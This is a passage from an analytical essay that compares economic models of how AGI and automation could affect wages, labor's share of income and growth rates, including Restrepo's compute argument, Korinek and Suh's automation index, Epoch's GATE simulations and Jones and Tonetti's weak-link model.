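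Mistakes about units can also change the conclusion. Lichtenberg's article gives 10¹⁸ operations per second as the computing power of all human brains combined, but that is Restrepo's upper estimate for one brain. If the article were right, the chips sold by 2025 would already have 40,000 times the computing power of all human brains combined, and AGI would reduce labor's share to almost nothing as soon as it arrived.

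Benzell sees a more than 90% chance that AGI will greatly reduce the labor share within a century of its arrival, perhaps to 5–20%, but a less than 10% chance that it will push the share below 1%. These are personal guesses that the paper didn't change. They are at least compatible with the theorem, since the timing of the result it predicts depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

### Scarce resources and constant returns

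Compute and labor are the only scarce inputs in Restrepo's main model. Thompson and colleagues object that materials such as rare earths could limit growth no matter how much work AI can do. Benzell adds that workers who left for a no-AGI zone would need land and wood, and a rich AI economy might already have bought both.

Restrepo accepts that his proof that total wages can't fall fails when resources are scarce, but he replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, the sum of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise, and people own those resources as well as their labor. That increase would help someone who owns farmland, but a tenant could still end up worse off.

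Scarcity does much less to protect labor's share. Even if land becomes expensive, employers won't pay a worker more than the cost of the chips that could replace them. Landowners may take a larger part of total income, but the same limit determines how workers and chip owners divide the rest. Workers keep a substantial share only if compute is scarce. That could happen, since chips need electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state.

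Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption of constant returns to scale. Restrepo's production function combines how the economy makes things with how much people value them, and what people value changes as they get richer. They spend more of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment, and may stop wanting more of some goods. Some people also want fulfilling work for its own sake, which full automation would take away.

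These points weaken the claim that output grows in step with compute. They also weaken the no-AGI zone argument, because a small community might produce less per person than a large economy with many specialists. But the cap on wages applies even without constant returns, as long as compute can replace the worker. Richer consumers therefore protect labor's share only if they want services that AI can't substitute for at any price.

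### Where the compute comes from

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. But someone has to pay for the chips, and it isn't obvious that the revenue from them can fund their expansion indefinitely.

Suppose wages are fixed, each dollar of chips adds 40 cents a year to output, a quarter of the chips wear out every year, and the economy reinvests half its output in new ones. Each dollar of chips then funds 20 cents of investment a year, but replacing the worn-out chips costs 25 cents. The stock stops growing when it is worth ten times annual wages. At that point, income from chips is four times wages, and labor keeps 20% of income permanently, even though AI can do everything. If each dollar of chips instead added more than 50 cents a year to output, the stock would keep growing and labor's share would fall toward zero.

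Thompson and colleagues mean this kind of outcome when they say compute might level off. The natural way to avoid it is for chip prices to fall, so that a dollar buys more computing. But as microprocessor progress slowed, annual improvement in performance per dollar also fell, from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Thompson and colleagues expect miniaturization to become harder as components approach the size of atoms. Specialized AI chips have done better, and Epoch estimates that they become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

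AI spending can't keep growing at its recent rate for long unless the economy grows faster. Epoch expects investment in AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. In June 2026, it projected that the combined capital spending of five large technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow later that year. The leading AI developers have been buying and renting compute faster than the world adds it, so the growth of their compute must eventually slow to the global rate unless total investment accelerates.

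All this means the dates in the table are probably too early, but it doesn't refute Restrepo's premise, which requires compute to keep growing, at any speed. Benzell argues that the long-run growth rate in such an economy depends on how much of its output society saves and reinvests. On that view, whether labor's share reaches zero depends partly on decisions about saving, which Restrepo's model leaves out.

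### Whether workers gain from here onward

The reassuring result about total wages compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute at all. Thompson and colleagues point out that today's economy already has a lot of automation, and that moving from partial to full automation might make workers worse off. They cite research by David Autor and Neil Thompson finding that wages have historically fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of a job.

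The two-task economy shows how both claims can be true. With 40,000 units of compute, the wage falls from 10 to 1 the day AGI arrives. That is still twice the 0.5 workers would earn with no compute, so Restrepo's theorem holds.

Workers can't escape this by setting up a no-AGI zone with their old tools. In the old economy, each worker used 400 units of compute to produce 20 units of output. Once AGI arrives, chips are worth so much elsewhere that renting those 400 units costs 100, more than the worker produces. Without them, the zone can offer a wage of only 0.5. Fradkin calls the idea that people could recreate their own economy "a ridiculous argument". As a thought experiment, it does establish a minimum for total wages, but that minimum could be far below what people earn now.

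Benzell raises another problem that the model leaves out. Investors might stop building equipment for people to use because building AI pays better, and firms and families might spend less on training. Human productivity would then decline, and wages could fall even in an economy with no shortage of land or energy.

Restrepo warns that inequality may rise sharply when algorithms are the constraint, and he doesn't claim that everyone gains. He considers the distribution of income from compute a central problem, and suggests paying everyone a universal income or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns. In the example with 40,000 units of compute and AGI, chip owners receive 10,000 of the 10,100 units of output. A 9% tax on their income would be enough to restore every worker to the old wage of 10.

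## The case that wages and growth change before every task is automated

In Restrepo's model, labor's share of income reaches zero only in the long run, when machines do at least part of all essential work. Wages and growth could change much earlier, while there are still many tasks that only people do. Korinek and Suh show how by ranking tasks from simplest to most complex and using an automation index to track how far up the ranking automation has reached.

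The earlier example with 20 units of machines, 2 of labor and an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks is a case of their model.

### When labor stops being scarce

While machines can do only a few tasks, all 20 units of machines work on those tasks and the 2 units of labor must do the rest. Labor is scarce and earns more than machines do. As the index rises, machines spread over more tasks and people concentrate on fewer.

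| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Rent per machine | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 7.3 | 3.31 | 0.03 | 91% |
| 70% | 14.4 | 4.66 | 0.25 | 65% |
| 90% | 22.0 | 1.21 | 0.98 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 22.0 | 1 | 1 | 9% |

Labor stops being scarce when the share of tasks machines can do reaches machines ÷ (machines + labor), which is 20/22, or about 91%. From then on, the tasks only people can do are too few to occupy everyone, so some people work at the same tasks as machines and earn the same. Output equals machines plus labor, as in Restrepo's AGI economy, so one more worker adds no more to output than one more machine. But machines still can't do about 9% of the tasks, so production would stop if everyone stopped working.

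The wage starts falling long before that, at about 70%, where the displacement effect described earlier overtakes the productivity effect.

Wages can fall abruptly. Korinek and Suh give a case with ten units of machines per worker and an elasticity of only 0.2. Wages rise at an increasing rate until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then start to fall at around 83%, dropping by about 85%. Labor stops being scarce at 91% in this case too, because that point depends only on the ratio of machines to workers. The low elasticity makes the boom bigger and the fall steeper. So rapidly rising wages during rapid automation would not be good evidence that wages won't fall.

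These percentages are not forecasts. Applying them to a real economy would require counting its machines by how many workers they could replace, and nobody has a good way to do that.

### The race between automation and capital

A larger stock of machines delays the fall in wages. With 200 units of machines instead of 20, labor stays scarce until machines can do 99% of tasks, and the wage when they can do 90% is 30.5 instead of 1.21. Wages therefore depend on whether the stock of machines grows fast enough to keep up with the spread of automation.

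Suppose people start with half of all tasks to themselves, this fraction halves every decade, and the number of workers doesn't change. The table shows the wage for different rates of growth in machines.

| Machines, each decade | Wage at start | After 20 years | After 40 years | After 60 years | Labor share after 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple | 3.3 | 26.8 | 214 | 1,588 | 31% |
| Double | 3.3 | 12.9 | 20.9 | 23.9 | 4% |
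| Grow by half | 3.3 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Stay at 20 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9% |

The wage can rise without limit only if machines multiply faster than the share of tasks left to people shrinks. If the two rates are equal, the wage levels off, here at 25. If machines multiply more slowly, the wage eventually drops to 1.

The labor share is harder to preserve. It levels off above zero only if machines quadruple every decade, so even in the top row it keeps falling while pay rises almost 500-fold. After 60 years, the labor share is higher in the bottom row than in the second, but the wage is 24 times lower.

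In Korinek and Suh's model, households decide how much to save. Automation raises the return on capital, which encourages people to build more machines, but they stop adding machines once the return no longer compensates them for delaying consumption and for wear on the machines. This limits how much capital can help at any given level of automation.

Their scenarios differ mainly in how many very complex tasks exist:

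- With business as usual, complexity has no upper limit, and wages may rise forever.
- In the two AGI scenarios, complexity has a maximum, and machines can do every task after 20 years in one version and 5 in the other. These dates follow predictions by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Wages may rise on the way, but they collapse by the time automation is complete, because no amount of capital can make labor scarce again.
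- In a "bout of automation", machines take over many tasks in a short time but never all of them, perhaps because laws or customs protect some. Wages can fall early if capital doesn't keep up. They could later recover, since people still have work that machines can't do.

Korinek and Suh give two versions of the condition for permanently rising wages. In one abstract, automation must be slow enough, and in the other, there must be a sufficiently "thick infinite tail" of complex tasks. These are much the same in the model, because the share of tasks left to people shrinks at a rate equal to the growth of the automation index multiplied by the thinness of the tail. Slower progress and a thicker tail therefore both give capital more time to accumulate.

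Output keeps growing after wages collapse. After full automation, it eventually grows at a constant rate of (A − ρ − δ)/η, where A is the yearly output of a unit of capital, ρ measures households' impatience, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and η measures how much households dislike changes in their consumption over time. If A is 20%, ρ is 4%, δ is 6% and η is 2, the economy grows by 5% a year while the wage stays at A.

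That outcome assumes that people can make more of everything except labor. If some other input is also fixed, wages can end up lower. Suppose land always receives a fifth of income and its supply can't increase. When the combined stock of machines and workers grows tenfold, output rises only 6.3-fold and the wage falls by 37%. Productivity would have to rise by 58% to restore the wage. Korinek and Suh think automated research could produce gains like this, which would raise the returns to labor, capital and land together. How workers fare after full automation therefore depends on whether better technology outweighs the growing scarcity of resources such as land.

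### Why the wage and the labor share have different thresholds

The labor share can fall while pay rises, because the two depend differently on how easily AI replaces people. Suppose that ordinary capital, such as buildings and vehicles, always earns a fraction α of income. Labor and AI share the rest, with an elasticity of substitution ε between them, and AI's part of that remainder is s. If the effective amount of AI grows by a small percentage g while ordinary capital stays fixed, then

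change in the wage = (1/ε − α) × s × g

change in the labor share = (1/ε − 1) × s × g.

The 1/ε term reflects how much scarcer labor becomes relative to AI. The wage formula includes −α because AI and labor compete for the same buildings and vehicles.

The labor share falls if ε is above 1, but the wage falls only if ε is above 1/α. If ordinary capital earns a third of income (α = 1/3), the wage threshold is 3. The next table shows the effects of a 10% increase in AI when α is 1/3 and s is 10%. All changes are percentages of the starting level.

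| Elasticity between labor and AI | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.67% | +1.67% | +1.0% |
| 2 | +0.67% | +0.17% | −0.5% |
| 5 | +0.67% | −0.13% | −0.8% |

Yango finds that better AI usually raises wages because it can replace people in some tasks while still raising the value of labor overall.

The wage threshold depends on how investment in ordinary capital responds. If firms also add buildings and vehicles until the return on them is back to normal, the drag from α disappears, and wages rise at any finite elasticity. In the short run, however, an improvement in AI can draw investment away from ordinary capital, as it does in Yango's simulations, which leaves people with less to work with. Those simulations model an improvement whose effects fade over time, so they are better evidence about a burst of progress than about AGI.

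Averages can hide large differences between workers too. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published through its Anthropic Institute, models the US economy up to 2030 with two groups of occupations. In the model, AI can take over tasks in cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, but not in the rest, such as construction.

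In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. Compared with a world without AI, GDP is 32% higher, cognitive wages are 11.5% lower, and other wages are 34% higher. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The labor share falls from 60% to 45%, but because GDP is larger, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI.

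Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and in the mildest one GDP is only 1.6% higher. Nearly all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. They assume that capital is slow to expand before 2030, which is why its owners receive so much of the gain. In their model's long run, firms can always build more machines, and workers receive the gains from AI through higher wages. This result holds only while people keep a large part of the work, and the model does not include robots that could take over physical jobs.

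### Three routes to explosive growth

Some economists expect growth far above 15%. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines growth as explosive if world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30% in a year. It describes three ways AI could cause such growth, only one of which works without near-complete automation.

AI could speed up growth by doing research. Today, a richer economy can build more machines but can't quickly produce more researchers. If AI can do research, higher output pays for more AI researchers, who improve technology, which raises output again. This loop doesn't necessarily speed up, because ideas become harder to find over time. In one model, output is technology × K^β, where K is everything investment can build, including AI workers. Growth accelerates if β plus a measure of the returns to research exceeds one. The model uses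 an estimate of 0.32 for the returns to research in the US economy, so β has to be above 0.68. This means that doubling K without any new technology must raise output by at least 60%.

That condition is not demanding if AI can do all the work involved, but it is much harder to meet if AI can do only the thinking. Korinek and colleagues find that research adds well under 1% to labor productivity by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because physical tasks slow research down. They acknowledge that their estimate omits some of the feedback and is probably a lower bound.

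Another route needs no new technology, only cheap AI workers. If an AI system that can do an average worker's job costs little enough, the economy can multiply its workforce by reinvesting its output. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000,

where s is the fraction of output the economy saves. They estimate the cost at $15,000, assuming AI needs 10¹⁵ operations per second to match a brain. An economy would then have to save about 20% of its output, which is normal. At 10¹⁶ operations per second, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything. Hardware prices were halving every 2.5 years or so when they wrote, which would make up the factor of ten in a little over eight years.

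These costs cover compute and electricity but not robots. Erdil and Besiroglu say an industrial robot for a job like spot welding costs about $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, each worker would cost $115,000 and the required saving rate would be 83%. Many AI workers wouldn't need a robot, and mass production would make robots cheaper, but the calculation still depends heavily on automating physical work cheaply.

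The remaining route bears on partial automation. If machines take over 90% of tasks and become so plentiful there that those tasks cost practically nothing, people concentrate on the other 10%, with ten times as many workers per task. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/f², where f is the fraction of tasks left to people, or a hundredfold in this case. One factor of ten comes from having a tenth as many tasks with a significant cost, and the other from having ten times as many people on each.

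Human labor is still important in this economy. Because automated tasks are practically free, people earn nearly all the income, and the wage rises a hundredfold too. Production could still depend entirely on people even with growth this fast.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the least robust of their arguments. It assumes unlimited machines on every automated task, which matters a great deal:

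| Machine workers per person | Increase in output with 90% of tasks automated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold |
| 9 | 10-fold |
| 100 | 55-fold |
| Unlimited | 100-fold |

By the earlier estimates, the world's chips can't yet supply one machine worker per person. The result also depends on the elasticity between tasks, for which Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87, taken from estimates for capital and labor. The formula gives a 66-fold increase at the low end of that range and about a 50-million-fold increase at the high end. The higher figure mostly shows that it is unreasonable to assume unlimited machines. Elasticities between tasks may also be lower than those between capital and labor. Jones and Tonetti assume that they are, and their simulations lead them to a much less dramatic conclusion.

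The speed of the increase matters at least as much as its size. A hundredfold increase averages at least 30% growth a year only if it happens within about 18 years, and a tenfold increase only if it happens within about nine. Spread over a century, the tenfold increase would add 2.3% a year, which is an ordinary growth rate.

### Objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine counterarguments and conclude that none is decisive. They take regulation seriously, because governments could monitor the large data centers needed to train advanced AI, and courts and hospitals could insist on human supervision. But they think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, since any country that held back would give up enormous wealth and perhaps military power. As a precedent, they cite Britain's bans on the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, which were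 meant to keep its industrial technology at home. Smugglers got around the bans from the 1780s on, and Britain had repealed them by the 1840s.

This is good evidence that countries struggle to keep a technology from others, but weaker evidence about whether a country will let machines replace its own judges and nurses, because the people who enforce restrictions on replacing those workers often benefit from them.

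Resources could also run short. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the same work, suggests that energy use could expand about 1,000-fold and urban land about 100-fold. If both had to grow as fast as output, growth of 30% a year would reach the land limit after 18 years and the energy limit after 26. More efficient use would delay this. The limits seem to allow explosive growth, but not for a century.

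Automation might take too long. Epoch AI estimates that full automation could plausibly require up to ten billion times as much computation as AI's first economic effects, and expects progress in hardware and efficiency to close that gap in under 40 years. Unreliable AI is a more serious problem for the partial-automation argument. Epoch AI accepts that needing people to supervise a quarter of all tasks could prevent explosive growth if those tasks were strong complements to the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century.

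### How much partial automation is enough

The forum post *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* tests the partial-automation argument in Tom Davidson's 2023 model. In that model, the share of tasks AI can do depends on the computation used in the largest training run so far. The post adds a ceiling, so that automation proceeds as in the original model until it reaches a set share of tasks, then stops permanently.

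| Ceiling on automation | Peak growth of world output | Years of double-digit growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | None |
| 40% | 12% | 2044–2049 |
| 60% | 23% | 2038–2048 |
| 80% | 44% | 2038–2052 |
| 90% | 60% | 2038–2072 |
| 100% | 85% | 2037 onward |

Growth eventually slows in every row but the last, because the tasks that never improve hold back everything else, but the boom before that can last for decades. The post also models cases where some hard tasks, such as those in robotics, require up to a billion times more training computation than the rest. Growth still reaches double digits by 2038, although full automation can take another 41 years.

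Epoch AI makes a stronger claim with GATE, its model of AI and the world economy. In *GATE* (2025), investment in chips and research lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and funds more investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth "may exceed 20%" once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and that growth above 30% requires automating 50–70% of tasks.

These results come from the model's default settings. Potlogea and Ho also ran a version in which AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers never find other work. In that version, growth was 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks. That would still be extraordinary, but the often-repeated claim that growth exceeds 20% when 30–40% of tasks are automated holds only without these obstacles.

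Even the default result depends heavily on how fast tasks are automated. At GATE's default elasticity between tasks of about 0.6, automating 30% of tasks raises output about 2.5-fold at most, if machines are unlimited and other capital keeps up. That is 20% growth a year if it happens over five years, but less than 5% a year if it takes 20. GATE produces the faster version, with growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely.

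The model reaches this result through enormous investment. A single planner chooses investment to maximize the value of present and future consumption. In 2025, this planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI, about a quarter of world output and at least 25 times the actual spending expected for 2026. Adding uncertainty and the uncaptured value of research reduces the planner's figure to about 15% of output, still far more than investors have spent. Potlogea and Ho interpret the gap partly as a sign that the world is investing too little. It could equally mean that the model omits something investors can see, which they acknowledge.

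The planner also invests this much because full automation lies ahead. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* states the assumption that AI can eventually do any task, given enough computation and innovation. Growth of 20% when AI has automated 30% of tasks therefore doesn't imply that an economy would grow that fast if automation stopped at 30%. In the forum post, capping automation at 20% and 40% of tasks gives peak growth of only 6% and 12%, respectively.

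Other omissions lower GATE's growth estimates. The model has no productivity growth outside AI, and it can't represent AI systems that rapidly improve their own software without more chips. Potlogea and Ho conclude that very confident predictions either way are a mistake, and Epoch AI doesn't present the model's output as its forecast. That caution seems right, because the simulations make it hard to dismiss very fast growth before full automation but give little reason to expect it once any particular share of tasks is automated.

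GATE's default run also assumes that workers displaced by AI move smoothly into the tasks AI can't yet do, and much of the early boom comes from people doing more of this remaining work. If displaced workers left the workforce instead, automating the same 30% of tasks would raise output by at most 73% rather than about 150%.

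## The case that a few unautomated tasks keep human labor essential

Jones and Tonetti use the same kind of task model as the simulations of explosive growth, but they expect growth to speed up slowly, even if AI eventually transforms the economy. They reason that output depends on every task, including those machines are worst at. As long as people do some of these tasks, their slow improvement limits how fast output can grow.

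Proponents of this view call the unautomated tasks weak links. The idea comes from the economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 O-ring theory is named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. One brittle seal was enough to destroy the shuttle, however good its other parts were.

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at only 0.3, so the scarcest task would limit total output even if machines did every other task in unlimited amounts.

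Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. Although the computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

The same reasoning applies within a job. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Jones argues that this is because radiologists do more than read scans, and automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise the pay for the rest. A self-driving car, by contrast, takes over everything an Uber driver does, so drivers' pay falls. Radiologists' pay might have risen just because patients needed more scans, so this example illustrates the argument without really testing it.

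### What perfect automation would add

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while nothing else changes. Let A be the output of those tasks and B the output of all the others. With an elasticity of 0.5 and suitable units, total output Y satisfies

1/Y = 1/A + 1/B.

Each group's share of income is its own term divided by 1/Y. If the automated tasks earn a share s, then 1/B equals (1 − s)/Y. When A becomes infinite, 1/A disappears and output rises to B, which is Y/(1 − s). For any other elasticity σ below one, every term is raised to the power (1 − σ)/σ, and the same steps give

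new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| Elasticity between tasks | 2% of income automated | One third | Half | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8 | 8,000 |

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution between software and other goods is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3.

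Cognitive labor accounts for a much larger share of GDP. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for work someone could do remotely on a computer. They calculate that perfectly automating that third of the economy would raise output by 18%, although the formula gives a figure closer to 19%. Even perfect automation of tasks that earn 95% of income would multiply output by only 3.6.

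The published version of Jones's essay also arrives at 19%, but from different assumptions. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the essay assumes that cognitive labor makes up half of all inputs, not a third. With that share, 19% fits an elasticity of 0.2, the value the blog Bayesian Investor attributed to Jones and Tonetti's model in July 2026. The result is the same because the larger amount of automation and the lower elasticity offset each other.

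All these figures hold the number of people working on the remaining tasks constant. For cognitive labor, this means the workers AI replaces do no other work. If they moved to the remaining tasks and doubled the labor there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be 48%, not 19%. In the 95% case, if the remaining tasks received 20 times as much labor and capital, output would rise 72-fold instead of 3.6-fold.

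This explains much of the gap between these numbers and Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold increase from automating 90% of tasks. Their increase would be only tenfold if displaced workers didn't move into the remaining tasks. Office workers can't all become electricians or nurses within a year or two, so Jones and Tonetti's assumption is reasonable for sudden automation. It is much too pessimistic over several decades, and they drop it in their long-run simulations.

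### Measuring seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti wanted to base those simulations on history, so they first estimated how much automation has contributed to growth. They look at total factor productivity, the part of output growth that increases in capital and labor don't explain. For US private business, it grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. In their model,

productivity growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement).

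The baseline covers how fast people get better at their tasks, plus any other source of growth. They estimate that the baseline was about −0.1% a year and that machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. With an average capital share of 35%, these estimates give the 1.2%.

Automating a task brings no immediate benefit, because firms switch from workers to machines when the two cost the same. The benefit comes later, as the machine keeps improving faster than a worker would have.

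To measure this benefit, Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken on no new tasks. Automated work would have become so cheap that the capital share fell almost to zero, and further improvements in machines would hardly have mattered. Productivity growth would have been 87% lower.

These estimates are based on the history of automation that Jones and Tonetti compiled with ChatGPT's Deep Research. For each sector, they asked it to list tasks that people could in principle do and that were essential in 1950 and still are. They then asked what fraction of each task was automated at various dates, and averaged the answers with equal weights.

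| | 1950 | 1975 | 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 33% | 55% | 72% | 81% |
| Capital share of income | 35% | 33% | 33% | 42% |

By this estimate, people did only 19% of tasks in 2023 but received 58% of income, because machines had become so good at the other 81% that those tasks were cheap.

Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, it would take almost 80 years for people's share of tasks to fall from 19% to 5%. Jones and Tonetti estimate a rate of more than 4% for the computer industry, which would shorten this to just over 30 years.

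I would be a mistake to lean heavily on these numbers.

A small change in assumptions would overturn these results. If machines had taken over tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, they would have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and the baseline would account for nearly all productivity growth. In a disclaimer to their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

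The estimates have also changed between versions. In the January draft, stopping automation in 1950 eliminated essentially all later productivity growth. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a February talk, puts automation's contribution to growth at around half. The 87% figure comes from the March draft, which still includes a warning that its numbers may change.

### What computers earn

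Jones has simpler evidence that doesn't depend on ChatGPT. As described earlier, the share of US private-business income paid to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, after rising from about 3.7% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s.

When tasks are complements, computing's share of income falls because the return on each unit of computing power drops faster than computing power grows. If computing power grows 100-fold while the return on each unit falls 200-fold, total income from computing halves.

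This is good evidence that cheap computing didn't replace most other inputs over the past 25 years. It is less informative about AI, because the figures come from a 2024 data release, which misses most of the boom in AI data centers. The share also falls as computing gets cheaper but rises as computers take on new tasks, so AI that took over many human tasks at once could reverse the decline even if the elasticity between tasks stayed the same.

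### Three long-run outcomes

The long-run outcome depends on the few tasks that are hardest for machines. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities, which differ only in how good machines can become at those tasks.

| | Tasks people do | Capital share | Eventual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | None after some date | 100% | Explosive |
| Baseline | Ever fewer, but never none | About 36% | Depends on how fast machines improve |
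| Incomplete automation | 3% forever | 0% | 0.5% a year |

If machines do 97% of tasks and people do the other 3%, the machines' work becomes so cheap that it earns almost nothing, and nearly all income goes to people. Labor's share of income goes to zero only if machines can do every task, as they can in Restrepo's model.

In the case where some tasks remain unautomated, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti set this rate at 0.5% a year by introspection, to be consistent with their low historical estimates.

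This apparent stagnation would come after a large increase in income. If people go from doing 19% of tasks to 3% and machines become unlimited on the rest, the model implies that output per person rises about 18-fold, even if people never get better at anything. At the historical growth rate of 2% a year, that increase would take about 145 years.

In the baseline, people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero, but they still receive about 64% of income, and production remains impossible without them. Improvements in machines push capital's share of income down just as fast as automation pushes it up, so a stable share wouldn't show that automation had stalled.

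This balance depends on the curve Jones and Tonetti use to describe how machine productivity falls from easy tasks to hard ones. They fit the curve to the four dates in the table of past automation. Other assumptions give different results. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) assumes that machines improve as they accumulate data, and finds that the capital share can rise even when tasks are complements, because machines spread to new tasks quickly enough.

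Jones and Tonetti don't claim to know which outcome will happen. Economists can learn from history how quickly machines took over the tasks they now do, but not whether machines will ever do the last ones.

### How quickly growth speeds up

The long-run simulations add the research loop described earlier, in which higher output funds research that raises output further. Here, new ideas also let machines take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds.

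In the slower version, AI continues historical patterns, with machines improving 3.6 points a year faster than people. Growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than under constant growth, or 15% higher in Jones's updated slides from May 2026. All three long-run cases look almost the same for 75 years, because the economy doesn't come close to running out of tasks to automate. In the full-automation case, income becomes infinite after about two centuries, according to Balsinde's summary.

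In the faster version, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, though in Jones's May slides it reaches 13% by that year. Unless some essential task always requires people, income becomes infinite before 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so this is better read as the point where the model, which leaves out limits such as land and energy, breaks down.

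The dates in the faster version also need some care because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the normal US rate. The simulation is more useful for estimating how long the process takes, which is roughly 40 years from the time machines everywhere start improving that fast.

Whether growth explodes in the baseline depends on a number Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly new ideas lead to further ideas through higher output. If Φ is above one, growth explodes. If it is below one, growth per person eventually settles at

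Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ).

Φ is 2.06 in the computer version and 0.95 in the historical one. With population growth of 1% a year, a value of 0.95 implies eventual growth of 19% a year, while 0.90 implies only 9%. In the January draft, the estimated value was above one. The model is a poor guide to the very long run because small changes in the estimates change its prediction from fast growth to explosive growth. The predicted slow start is more robust. Income in 2060 was 19% above trend in the January draft, close to the later estimates of 13% and 15%.

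Jones argues that weak links may bring AI's dangers forward even as they delay its benefits. Large gains require automating nearly every link, but someone using AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab would need to break only one.

### Objections to the weak-link argument

Many AI researchers find this kind of model unconvincing. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, remarks that a growth economist would have recognized the model's building blocks ten years ago. He suggests several ways AI could depart from the history the model draws on.

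One objection is that companies will aim their research at the bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti's model rules this out, because a single stock of ideas improves machines on all tasks in fixed proportion. In reality, companies would have a huge incentive to target the bottlenecks, and it would grow as more income went to the remaining human tasks. But companies have always had reasons to automate their most expensive work, and the historical estimates already include the results. This objection would change the forecast much only if AI made targeted research more effective than it has been.

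Coey also thinks AI may make research more productive, including research on AI. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas become much harder to find. In their model, doubling the stock of ideas cuts the growth rate of ideas from a given research budget to an eighth. If AI changed that to a quarter, Φ in the historical version would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. By their rough formula, 1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × initial growth), the explosion would still take more than a century at an initial growth rate of 2%.

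That calculation treats all ideas alike, so it can't represent AI systems that rapidly improve their own successors. A model that included such systems might give a much faster result, particularly if better AI also sped up automation directly. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent growth model in which output can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers, which can be multiplied through investment, unlike people. This matters only if digital workers can do the bottleneck tasks. Otherwise, they are just more machines for the tasks machines already do, and the model predicts small gains from those.

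AI could also help people do the bottleneck tasks better without replacing them. Jones and Tonetti rule this out by assuming that each task uses either machines or people. If AI tools made nurses and electricians 2% more productive every year, long-run growth in the incomplete case would be at least 2% instead of 0.5%, and people would be as essential as before.

Bayesian Investor makes a more basic objection, that AI and robots will soon be general enough to do any human work that growth depends on. The blog forecasts that robots will match a typical person at general labor around the end of this decade, and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. On this view, the elasticity between tasks hardly matters, because people won't be the scarce input for long.

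Jones and Tonetti disagree with Bayesian Investor mostly about technology, not economics. Jones and Tonetti's model produces explosive growth once machines can do everything, but they list tasks they think people will keep for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia during a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to exceed human productivity by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are necessary for growth.

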